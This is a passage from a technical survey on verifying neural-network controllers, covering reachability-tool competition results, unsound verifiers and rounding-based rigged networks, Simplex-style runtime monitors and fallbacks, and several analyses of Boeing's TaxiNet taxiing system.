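| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | undecided, 5.6 s | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s | – |
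| Airplane | violated, 6.8 s | violated, 6.1 s | violated, 1.9 s | – |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided, 9.5 s | – |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | undecided | – |
| Robot navigation, robust training | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s | proved, 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided, 95 s | – | undecided, 7.5 s | – |

The two navigation rows cover two controllers for the same task. Developers trained the second on sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the first, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 starting boxes instead of 640. For engineers who can retrain their controller, training on sets may help more than a better verifier.

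A modelling choice reversed the result for the single pendulum. The benchmark's controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command in between. immrax can't represent this, so it analyses a version in which the controller reacts continuously. In that version the pendulum enters the safe range too late, whereas the other three tools proved the original version safe. The same simplification applies to all of immrax's results, including its very fast proof for the cruise controller. Its result for a sixth system, the attitude control of a rigid body, is unclear because the report lists it as violated in one place and verified in another.

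### Confirming a violation

Before attempting a proof, CORA simulates random runs to look for failures. If a run violates the requirement, CORA analyses it again with reachability, because ordinary simulation only approximates the motion and a small violation could be a numerical error. The reachability analysis starts from a single point instead of a large set, so it produces a thin tube that contains the true trajectory. If the tube leaves the safe region, the violation is real for the model.

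CORA used this method to show that the airplane's controller fails. The airplane has to keep its sideways position and three angles between −1 and 1 for 2 seconds. JuliaReach also encloses its failing run, but it started from the highest permitted value in every dimension and found a violation within seven control steps. JuliaReach chose the same corner to show that the second double-pendulum controller fails, and CROWN-Reach had independently found that failure from the same point.

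### Where the enclosures became too large

The tools produced a proof or a counterexample for the full set of starting states of every system except spacecraft docking and CartPole, a pole balanced on a cart. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking problem's difficulty to its curved speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. This may be only part of the explanation, because CORA's computed sets of reachable states grew uncontrollably during the 40-second manoeuvre although its simulations looked stable, and JuliaReach succeeded with half the range of starting speeds.

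CartPole requires a decision every 0.02 seconds over a 10-second horizon, so the analysis has to pass through the network 500 times, and it must end with errors below a thousandth. CORA completed the proof only after every starting range was shrunk to 40% of its size, which in four dimensions leaves about 2.6% of the original set.

JuliaReach proved the quadrotor requirement only for starting ranges 100 times narrower in six dimensions, a trillionth of the original volume. CROWN-Reach proved it for the full set by splitting the set into 1,024 boxes, which took almost an hour. A claim that a tool "verified the quadrotor" therefore means little unless it specifies the set of starting states.

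The controllers were also small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The tools settled almost the same problems in 2025 as before, so the main progress that year was in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Proofs without a time limit

Reachability covers a fixed period, such as 5 seconds of braking. Another approach looks for a set of safe states that the system can never leave. In the lane example with an error of 0.1 metres, a car within 1 metre of the centre will always be within 0.6 metres of it after the next step. One check therefore proves that the car stays within 1 metre forever, and no error builds up over time.

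For larger systems, researchers train a second network, called a safety certificate, to describe such a set. They then combine the certificate, the controller and the plant into one network and give it to an ordinary verifier. Three tools in the 2026 network competition settled all 12 problems of this kind, proving six certificates valid and finding faults in the other six. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 problems in a related benchmark on the stability of a simplified quadrotor.

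A valid certificate is hard to find, and a faulty one does not show whether the system is safe. These proofs can also depend on a learned model of the plant. In the quadrotor benchmark, a small network replaces the equations of motion, so the result holds for the equations only if someone also bounds how far the network deviates from them.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. The neural network verification competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer marked incorrect. The counts for those eight ranged from one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 955 for Agate. NeuralSAT had 94.

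These figures include both false proofs and counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. It would help if the organisers counted false proofs separately, because those are the more dangerous error.

False proofs may also go unnoticed. The organisers reject a proof when another tool produces a valid counterexample, but a false proof earns full points if no tool finds one. ACT, for instance, reported proofs for all 200 problems about vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better on these networks, but the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

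The competition's total of "proofs" can include results that are not proofs, because some tools use weaker methods in some cases. SobolBox reports that a requirement holds when extensive sampling finds no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound. It earned full marks on two benchmarks this way. NNV and its successor n2v can fall back on conformal prediction, which gives probabilistic guarantees.

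Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. α,β-CROWN's developers contributed one in which they had hidden counterexamples, and their tool's only incorrect answer in the main track was on that benchmark.

A more lasting remedy is to require the verifier to output a proof. For the two-neuron network, the proof would list the three final cases and the bound for each. A much simpler program could then check that the cases cover the whole box and that the arithmetic is right, so nobody would have to trust the verifier. NeuralSAT's developers are among those working on ways to generate and check such proofs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues named mandatory proofs as a long-term goal in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), and they were still a long-term goal in 2026.

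### The deployed program

A checked certificate would still apply only to the network computed without rounding. With rounding, the result can depend on the order of operations. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the format can't represent 2^53 + 1. Reordered as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, the same sum gives 1. Graphics processors divide long sums among parallel units, so the order can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together.

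The rigged networks in *No Soundness in the Real World* contain a neuron that computes a sum of this kind and changes the network's behaviour according to the result. One of them, a classifier of handwritten digits, was 98.11% accurate on a graphics processor when it received ten images at once, but only 0.11% accurate on the same processor when it received one at a time. All ten verifier configurations in the study detected the easiest version of this trick to catch and missed the hardest. The hardest version did not trigger in any of the eight environments tested, so it is a warning about the verifiers more than a demonstrated attack.

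Rounding can also matter in networks that nobody has rigged. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a requirement on one machine and satisfy it on another. When they accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, 18 of CORA's proofs and 19 of NNV's went from being scored correct to incorrect. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules in 2026, so that a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the box and an output that only nearly violates the requirement can no longer overturn another tool's proof. This makes the scoring fairer, but when the margin is that narrow, the deployed network may still violate the requirement.

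*No Soundness in the Real World* points to two conditions under which a repair is possible, though it doesn't offer a finished one. The first is that the deployed program always performs its operations in the same known order, so a verifier can follow that order and its rounding exactly. The second is that the program uses fixed-point arithmetic, where developers can bound the rounding error. Many embedded devices already use quantised networks, whose weights are stored with only a few bits. However, quantising a network changes the function it computes, so the engineer has to verify the quantised version.

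For most control systems, an engineer can also require the proof to show a margin larger than the possible rounding error. If the proof shows that an output stays at least 0.1 above its lower limit, and rounding on the target hardware can shift the output by at most 0.001, the deployed network meets the limit too. The rigged networks would fail this test because their enormous weights make the possible rounding error large.

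The assumptions about the world outside the network are harder to fix. The cruise controller receives the exact distance and speed of the car ahead, with no camera or radar in between. In the unicycle problem, a small disturbance acts on the vehicle's acceleration, but JuliaReach treats it as constant throughout the run, so its proof doesn't cover a disturbance that varies.

A vertical collision-avoidance problem adds a pilot, who may respond to each advisory with any of several accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach simplified the problem by assuming a fixed rule for the pilot's choice. For an aircraft with an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, both tools proved the system safe when the pilot always picks the middle acceleration and found a violation when the pilot always picks the worst one.

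None of the 12 loops contains a camera. Researchers have tried to include one by proving properties of a second network that generates the images, notably for the aircraft taxiing system discussed later. Without such a network, the proof relies on an assumption about the error in the measured distance.

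## Monitoring and fallback control during operation

Nobody can establish in advance that a car's distance measurements will be accurate enough, on every road and in all weather, for a proof to apply. A runtime monitor in the car can check for signs that the measurements are too inaccurate and switch to a simpler, verified controller. How much the monitor helps depends on what it checks, how early it reacts and what the car does after an alarm.

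### What a monitor can check

The most direct monitor checks live measurements against the requirement itself, such as the 5-metre rule. But a car travelling at 20 metres per second can no longer avoid an obstacle 5 metres away, so an alarm at that point comes too late.

A monitor can instead check the assumptions behind the design. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, first verify a component under its assumptions and then monitor those assumptions in use, because verification before deployment can't settle assumptions about an environment that is not yet fixed. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, propose finding such assumptions systematically, which they call introspective environment modelling. The assumptions must be sufficient to guarantee the specification and efficient to check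 while the system runs, and ideally they are as weak as possible. For example, if a car stops in time with distance errors of up to 2 metres, a monitor that allows only 1 metre will raise needless alarms.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies a similar idea to neural perception. The method analyses the system without the network, derives the weakest condition on the network's outputs that keeps the system safe, and monitors whether the outputs meet it. However, in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021), Torfah, Junges and colleagues describe the work so far on environments with largely unknown objects as very preliminary.

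Out-of-distribution detection checks whether the current input resembles the training data. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes two methods. One compares the distribution of inputs and outputs in operation with that in training. The other records which combinations of neurons were active in training and raises an alarm when a new combination appears. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a detector should recognise both single unusual inputs and gradual shifts in the data.

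Out-of-distribution detection doesn't need a written requirement, but an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily dangerous. A network may recognise a car in a colour missing from its training data, and it may also fail on an ordinary image.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The usual way to act on an alarm is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts:

- An advanced controller normally drives the system. It may contain a neural network, and nobody needs to have verified it.
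- A safe controller can take over. It is simpler and verified, but usually slower or more cautious.
- A decision module, which engineers must also be able to trust, checks the state at regular intervals and selects the controller.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, give a rule for switching from the advanced controller to the safe one. The engineer first defines a safe set of states from which the safe controller can meet the requirement indefinitely. Every Δ seconds, the decision module computes all the states the system could reach within 2Δ seconds, whatever the advanced controller does. If any of them lies outside the safe set, the safe controller takes over. The look-ahead covers two periods because the next check is one period away and the safe controller may need another period to act.

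Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v* and must stop at least 5 metres away. The safe controller brakes at *b* = 6 metres per second squared, and the advanced controller could, at worst, accelerate at *a* = 3. With *T* = 2Δ, the car must switch once the distance falls below

5 + *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*)

After the 5 metres, the first term is the distance the car could cover before the safe controller acts, and the second is the braking distance from the speed it could have reached by then. At 20 metres per second with a check every 0.1 seconds, these terms are 4.06 and 35.36 metres, so the car switches at about 44.4 metres. With a check every half second, it would have to switch at 70.6 metres. A slower monitor therefore makes the car switch to the safe controller at a greater distance, even when nothing is wrong.

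The calculation also depends on the tyres' grip. If a wet road halves the deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 67 metres to stop from its original speed, so switching at 44.4 metres is much too late. The engineer must either assume the worst grip from the start or monitor the grip during operation.

SOTER returns control to the advanced controller only in states from which no action by that controller could take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ seconds. In the braking example, using exactly that boundary would return control after a second or two of braking, because a slower car needs less room to stop. The advanced controller might then accelerate again, and the two controllers could keep alternating. An engineer can reduce this switching by requiring a larger margin before control returns.

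Desai and colleagues prove that the system stays in the safe set if the timing, the safe controller and the rule for returning control meet certain conditions. The proof's only assumptions about the advanced controller are the range of commands it can issue and how often it runs. The main attraction of Simplex for learned components is therefore that even a very large network needs no proof of its own.

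### SOTER and Ulgen

SOTER is a programming language and compiler for building systems that can switch from one controller to a safe one. The programmer names the two controllers, sets the checking period, and supplies one function that decides when to switch and another that decides when to return control. The compiler generates the decision module. Designing the safe controller and computing the reachable states are still the hard parts, and Desai and colleagues used separate tools for them.

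The researchers tested SOTER on a drone patrolling a city. One module kept the drone clear of obstacles between waypoints, another checked routes from a planner that the researchers had deliberately given bugs, and a third kept the battery from running out in flight. The third module made the drone land if the worst-case battery drain over the next two checking periods would leave too little charge to land from the maximum height. On a short course, the drone took an average of 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, 14 with SOTER and 24 with the safe controller alone.

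In 104 hours of simulated drone flight, a safe controller took over 109 times, each time averting a possible failure. The drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched to the safe controller, but the operating system ran that controller too late. If the crashes are not among the 109 takeovers, about a quarter of the dangerous situations ended in a crash. The crashes do not contradict the proof, which assumes that each controller runs on time. An ordinary operating system does not ensure this. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but they had not yet tried one.

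The advanced controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time, so the protection reduced performance only slightly. But the case study assumed stationary obstacles at known positions, no wind and accurate position estimates, which makes the task much easier than driving in traffic.

In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) moved SOTER to the Robot Operating System, a widely used robotics platform, and simulated a surveillance task with several robots. *ULGEN* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023) introduced Ulgen, which lifts several of SOTER's restrictions. A module can have more than two controllers, for instance one for each kind of weather, and the programmer assigns each controller a region of states. These regions must cover the module's whole operating region without overlapping. A well-formed module that starts inside its operating region provably never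 leaves it.

In Ulgen, a decision module can run when a message arrives instead of at fixed times. Messages have priorities, so a request for a route to the charging station can overtake an ordinary route request. The checking rate can depend on which controller is active. In one example, both controllers run every 16 milliseconds, and the decision module checks after every 10 runs of the advanced controller (0.16 seconds) but only after every 50 runs of the safe one (0.8 seconds).

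Priorities also help when one module's switch requires another module to switch, a problem that SOTER left open. Yalcinkaya and colleagues tested Ulgen in five case studies, in simulation and on a real robot.

### Learning a monitor from simulation

A decision module can calculate how far a car will roll, but there is no comparable formula for when a camera network will fail. Torfah and colleagues use VerifAI to learn this from simulated runs, treating the network as a black box. The aim is a monitor that recognises when the system is about to leave its operational design domain, meaning here the conditions in which using the network is safe. The method works as follows:

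1. Sample scenarios from a Scenic program and simulate them.
2. Keep only quantities that the vehicle can measure reliably in operation.
3. Cut each run into short windows, and label each window by whether the system violates its requirement a little later. The delay, called the prediction horizon, must give the fallback enough time.
4. Learn a rule that predicts the label, such as a decision tree, with a higher penalty for missed failures than for false alarms.
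5. Run the system with the monitor, add its missed failures and false alarms to the data, and learn the rule again.

Torfah and colleagues tried the first four steps on TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental network for aircraft taxiing, which the earlier VerifAI study had also used. They learned a decision tree from 500 simulations, with the time of day, the weather and the aircraft's starting position as inputs. The tree raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, which fits the VerifAI study's finding about the aircraft's shadow.

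The aircraft still left the runway in many runs, near the 1,000-foot markers, where a long stretch of skid marks hid the centreline. More simulations with the first monitor's inputs would not have solved the problem, because those inputs contained nothing about skid marks. A second monitor, which also received information about skid marks over the last ten time steps, switched to the fallback in that stretch and returned control afterwards. The earlier study had dropped a tyre mark from its search as negligible.

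These results come from example runs without error rates, and a simple program stood in for the human who would take over. The bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) shows more clearly how the fifth step works. It applies a variant of the method to a simulated car that must not hit a parked one. The monitor receives two distances, two closing speeds and the steering angle, and is meant to predict a collision one second ahead. An alarm makes the car brake. Cluitmans ran 50 rounds of 2,000 simulations each and retrained the decision tree after every round.

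In an artificially easy scenario, where being in the same lane always led to a crash, no collisions occurred. In a more realistic scenario, with both cars on the road, the share of runs with a collision fell to almost zero after about 20 rounds, while the share with an alarm stayed fairly stable. In every remaining collision the alarm was late or missing, so braking worked whenever the warning came a full second ahead.

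In the third scenario, where the car pulls out from behind the parked one, collisions stayed rare as the monitor was refined, but in some later rounds it raised an alarm in nearly every run. Cluitmans attributes this to overfitting and considers the early monitors better overall. The thesis reports no false-alarm rate. Once the car has braked, the simulation can't show whether it would have crashed otherwise, and the random driving behaviour made it impossible to repeat the same run without the monitor.

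### Predicting danger from uncertain observations

A decision tree gives a yes-or-no answer without accounting for how much data supports it. Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, instead learn a model of how the system moves between states that the monitor can't observe directly. Each transition has a range of probabilities, which is wide where the simulations contain few examples. The monitor computes the highest risk compatible with these ranges, so a lack of data makes it more cautious. Further simulations then focus on situations where the risk estimate is still uncertain.

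In one test, an aircraft lands while vehicles cross the runway. The monitor uses 15 noisy observations to estimate the risk of a collision in the next 25 time steps. The table shows error rates averaged over all alarm thresholds from 0 to 1. The ideal monitor uses the true probabilities but receives the same noisy observations as the others.

| Monitor | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
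| Ideal | 72.5% | 16.4% |
| Learned model with probability ranges | 71.3% | 17.4% |
| Regression | 74.8% | 16.5% |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 38.3% | 50.3% |

The high share of missed dangers includes results at thresholds near 1, where a monitor almost never raises an alarm. An engineer would choose a much lower threshold. The useful result is that the learned model closely follows the ideal one, with slightly fewer missed dangers and slightly more false alarms. The conformal monitor misses far fewer dangers but raises three times as many false alarms. Skurka and colleagues attribute its low accuracy to a design meant for systems without random behaviour.

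The method has trouble with larger problems. On a more detailed airport model with about 10,800 states, every learned monitor was far from the ideal, and the run on a model twice that size did not finish within 12 hours. The tests also measure only the predictions and do not include an aborted landing, so they don't show whether 25 steps of warning would be enough.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether acting on an alarm helps, using simulated robot arms controlled by large vision and language models. It saves the complete state of the simulator and controller at many points in a run, then returns to each point and tries different responses. This solves the problem in Cluitmans's thesis, because the same run can continue both with and without an intervention.

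In one set of 66 failed runs, 14 contained a point from which continuing had at least an even chance of success, by a cautious estimate. Allowing for a scripted recovery as well, in which the arm pauses, sometimes puts down the object, and retracts, raised the number to 34. In the other 32 runs, no alarm, however early, would have made success that likely with either response. In other conditions, the scripted recovery made success less likely.

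### Faulty perception, unsafe fallbacks and false alarms

The most serious objection to runtime monitoring is that a monitor relying on the controller's camera and network misses the same obstacles as the controller. Switching to the fallback controller 3 metres earlier allows for a distance error of 3 metres, but not for an undetected obstacle. SOTER doesn't address this problem, since it assumes trustworthy position estimates.

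Torfah and colleagues advise against basing the TaxiNet monitor on the camera images or the network's output, and use the time and weather instead. Such a monitor can warn that conditions are bad for the network, but it can't detect a particular obstacle. Cheng (2023) lists checks on the perception itself, including ones that use redundant components, physical laws, consistency over time and the network's internal activity. A consistency check would flag a car 40 metres ahead that disappeared between two images taken a tenth of a second apart. Because this check can't find a car that the network never detected, the vehicle also needs a separate sensor such as radar.

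The fallback may also be unsafe in traffic. Suppose another car follows 15 metres behind at the same 20 metres per second, and its driver reacts one second after the first car brakes. If both cars brake equally hard, the second needs 20 metres more road than the first, which is more than the 15-metre gap, so it hits the first car. The safe set must therefore account for following traffic, and then there may be no single response that is always safe.

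Ulgen partly addresses this by supporting several controllers, so a vehicle could slow gently in one situation and change lanes in another. Another approach is to plan so that a safe fallback is always available. *AutoAgent0* (2026) cites Fallback-Safe MPC, which combines such planning with a calibrated monitor of the perception system. This approach is more convincing than adding emergency braking to a finished planner, but it still depends on predicting what other drivers will do.

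A fallback that keeps a vehicle safe can still prevent it from completing its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a framework that checks further ahead than the next possible collision and rejects commands that would make it impossible to reach a required checkpoint or the destination in time.

Frequent alarms remove much of the benefit of the advanced controller, and Torfah and colleagues warn that people start to ignore them. They therefore accept a few missed failures in exchange for fewer false alarms. This may be sensible if operators would otherwise switch the monitor off, but it gives up the guarantee that Simplex is meant to provide.

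Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate how many false alarms a monitor can afford. In simplified form, if a fraction *p* of runs would fail and the monitor detects every failure, the highest worthwhile false-alarm rate is

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (saving per detected failure) / (cost per false alarm)

If 10% of runs fail, an early stop saves 0.3 units of cost and a false alarm costs 1.2, monitoring reduces total cost only if the false-alarm rate is below about 2.8%. For the simulated robot arms, this limit was between 2.0% and 3.3%, even for an ideal monitor that detects every failure immediately. Using a real monitor tuned for 5% false alarms cost more than never intervening. The real monitors did well on the usual measures of detection quality in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 cost comparisons favoured them.

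Those limits don't apply to cars, because a failed run in that setting only wasted time before a reset. If one trip in 10,000 would end in a crash, and a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, false alarms on up to about 10% of the other trips would be worthwhile, provided the fallback prevents every crash.

Engineers can also limit false alarms directly. A monitor that checks ten times a second, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each check, raises about 36 false alarms an hour. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) therefore bounds the probability of a false alarm over a whole episode. The monitor accumulates evidence against a learned safety certificate and triggers the fallback when the evidence is strong enough. If the certificate is valid, the engineer can keep the chance of any alarm during the episode below, say, 5%. The bound does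 not limit missed failures, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it.

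## One aircraft taxiing system examined by several methods

TaxiNet is Boeing's experimental system for keeping an aircraft on the centreline of a runway or taxiway. A neural network estimates two quantities from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A hand-written controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. TaxiNet is a simple prototype not intended for deployment, but several groups have analysed it, or a smaller version of it, by simulation, probabilistic model checking and proof.

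### Four thousand simulated runs

Fremont and colleagues connected VerifAI to the X-Plane flight simulator, which renders the camera images and computes the aircraft's motion. Boeing gave them a trained network without describing its training images, so they did not know in advance where it might be weak. They later learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The figures below come from that copy.

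Their Scenic program varied six parameters:

- the starting distance from the centreline, up to 8 metres to either side
- the starting point along the runway, up to 2,000 metres from its beginning
- the starting angle, up to 30 degrees to either side
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- the type of cloud, from six options
- the amount of rain, which was zero in two thirds of the runs

Each run lasted 30 seconds. The aircraft could start well off the line, so the researchers used the weaker requirement described earlier, which allows it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line.

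TaxiNet met this requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. VerifAI drew the runs at random, so these percentages are fair estimates for the distribution in the Scenic program, with a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points on the 55.2%. They are a poor guide to performance in ordinary use, because a real aircraft would presumably not start a third of its runs more than 5 metres off the centreline.

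### From the error table to the causes

With only six parameters, Fremont and colleagues could look for patterns by plotting robustness against each one, without VerifAI's automatic analysis. TaxiNet did well in the late morning and consistently badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. The aircraft also veered far off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along it. The airport map showed another runway crossing this one at about 1,450 metres, where the centreline and edge markings disappeared in the simulated images.

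The poor results between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky were harder to explain, because the runway was bright, its markings were clear, and TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light was strongest. Comparing the images, the researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter, which would explain why TaxiNet did better at 2 pm under dark clouds than under a clear sky.

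To test this explanation, they fixed the aircraft's position and the weather, varied only the time of day, and ran the tests once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off. Performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon with shadows on, but the fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off. Because only the shadows differed, this comparison is much better evidence of a cause than the plots.

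The researchers then repeated the failing runs with the network's estimates replaced by the aircraft's true position and heading. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so they attributed all the failures to the network. This is right in that the controller works when its inputs are correct, but the test doesn't show how much error the controller can tolerate. A controller that ignored sudden jumps in the estimates might have met the requirement in some of the same scenes.

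### Retraining on better images

Fremont and colleagues next trained three new networks, using as many images as for the original:

| Network | Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original settings | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Random draws from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | Evenly spread draws from the same program | 83% | 0.6% |
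| Specialised | More images of the intersection and the runway's first 400 metres | 86% | 0.5% |

Since the training sets were the same size, the improvement came from the choice of images. Performance also became consistent throughout the day. However, the test runs came from the same Scenic program as most of the training images, so the new figures do not measure how well the networks would perform on another runway.

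Half of the specialised network's images came from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, compared with a fifth before. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres from the line. Over the rest of the runway, this network did worse than the other two new networks.

An engineer doesn't have to write such a program by hand. Over about 1,200 runs on the generic network, VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler moved 79% of its draws to between 1,400 and 1,600 metres and another 16% to between 1,200 and 1,400 metres.

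Adding failures to an existing training set worked less well. Starting from the generic network, the researchers enlarged its training and validation sets by 20% and trained it for another 20 passes through the data. With extra images from the general program, success rose from 82% to 85%. With images from the failure distribution the sampler had learned, it stayed at 82%, and with images of the intersection alone, it fell to 73%. Fremont and colleagues do not explain the drop, but perhaps the network adapted to images without markings at the expense of ordinary ones. In any case, counterexamples make good training data only in the right proportion, and an engineer has to test the retrained network on all cases, including those it used to handle.

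The best network still failed in 14% of runs, which the researchers call clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system. They completed only one round of testing, diagnosis and retraining.

### Replacing the camera with error rates

A 24-layer network that reads colour images of 360 by 200 pixels is hard to verify directly. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, therefore left both the camera and the network out of their model and kept only the network's error rates:

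1. Divide the cross-track error into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and the heading error into three bands of about 23 degrees.
2. Run the network on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and count how often it places each true band in each estimated band.
3. Turn the counts into probabilities. Of 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed roughly straight ahead, the network classified 4,748 correctly, 2,139 as turned to one side and 148 as turned to the other, which gives 67.5%, 30.4% and 2.1%.
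4. Combine these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. At each step, the model draws an estimate, the controller goes straight or turns, and the aircraft moves to a new band.
5. Compute the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the centreline or turned by more than 35 degrees.

PRISM, a standard program for analysing such models, took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps on a laptop. The size of the network does not affect the analysis, because the model contains only the bands.

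The researchers also tested a runtime guard that rejects an image when certain neurons show a pattern associated with large errors. About 82% of the images passed, and on those the network's accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. When an image fails, the system takes another, and after several failures in a row it stops. In the model, the guard lowered the probability of failure and the system rarely had to stop. But the model assumes that every new image has the same 82% chance of passing. An image taken a moment after a failure would probably contain the same problem, such as a shadow, so the real system could stop much more often.

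The model draws every error independently of the one before. Random errors to the left and right partly cancel out, but a shadow or a missing centreline can push the estimate in the same direction for many seconds and steer the aircraft off the runway. The computed failure probability can therefore be too low even if every error rate is exact.

Păsăreanu and colleagues state two further assumptions, that the images are representative and that conditions do not change over time. They computed confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but got no further than four steps in two hours. In computing the intervals, they treated any error that never occurred in the data as impossible.

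### Bright and dark images

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much the assumption of constant conditions matters by splitting Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading band correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. In dark images where the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing along it, the network was right in 499 and wrongly reported a turn to one particular side in 621.

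They then computed the probability of failure over two periods of 20 steps each. They assumed a probability of at least 90% that the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing along it, and assumed the worst case for the remaining 10%.

| First period | Second period | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
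| Mixed | Mixed | 30.7% |

The mixed figure comes from a single table of error rates for all images, as in the earlier study. It is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Using separate tables for different light levels partly corrects for the assumption that errors are independent, because poor light in the model now lasts for a whole period. Other lasting causes of error, such as an intersection, are still averaged in.

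The preparation took about 80 seconds, after which the researchers could analyse any sequence of bright and dark periods almost instantly. They also proved that, when the order of the periods is unknown, the failure probability over *k* periods is at most 1 − 0.694^*k* from suitable starting conditions. This bound is about 97% for ten periods, so it offers no useful assurance for this system. Watson and colleagues advise taking the high probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are so simplified.

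### Replacing the camera with an image generator

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a generative adversarial network to produce the camera's images, so that a proof could cover them without defining them pixel by pixel. In this type of network, a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from the training images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible.

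The researchers joined the generator to the controller's network, forming a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over all images the generator could produce there. Reachability analysis then tracked the aircraft from cell to cell.

The aircraft provably never leaves the runway, whose edges lie 10 metres from the centreline, if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. If it starts anywhere on the runway, up to 10 degrees off course, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The result was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably can't turn in time.

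This network, which later work calls TinyTaxiNet, reads grey images of 8 by 16 pixels and differs from the one the other groups analysed. The generator was trained on 10,000 X-Plane images of a single 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore does not cover an intersection a kilometre further on or the shadows at other times of day.

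Even for that stretch, the proof covers only images the generator can make. To measure how closely these match the training images, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8, because the extremes often produced images with odd artefacts. This is sensible, but it shrinks the set of images the proof covers.

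### Tighter proofs and better generators

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reanalysed the same small system. The original method bounds the steering separately from the motion and rounds up to whole cells after every step, which makes the computed region larger than necessary. Cai and colleagues analysed steering and motion together and ran two control steps before rounding. This reduced the computed region in which the aircraft finally settles from 661 cells to 240.

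The improvement matters when the margin is small. The two-step method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway when the cells were twice as wide and twice as high, or when the controller steered back more slowly, while the original method could not. But on a single machine, the analysis would have taken about 51 hours with one step at a time and 3,955 hours, or more than five months, with two.

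Cai and colleagues also applied the method to a braking car with a camera, but 38% of the starting cells remained undecided. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, decided all of them with the same generator, using 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. They mainly propose a different kind of generator, whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so that a proof covers a stated range of conditions rather than a range of numbers with no clear meaning.

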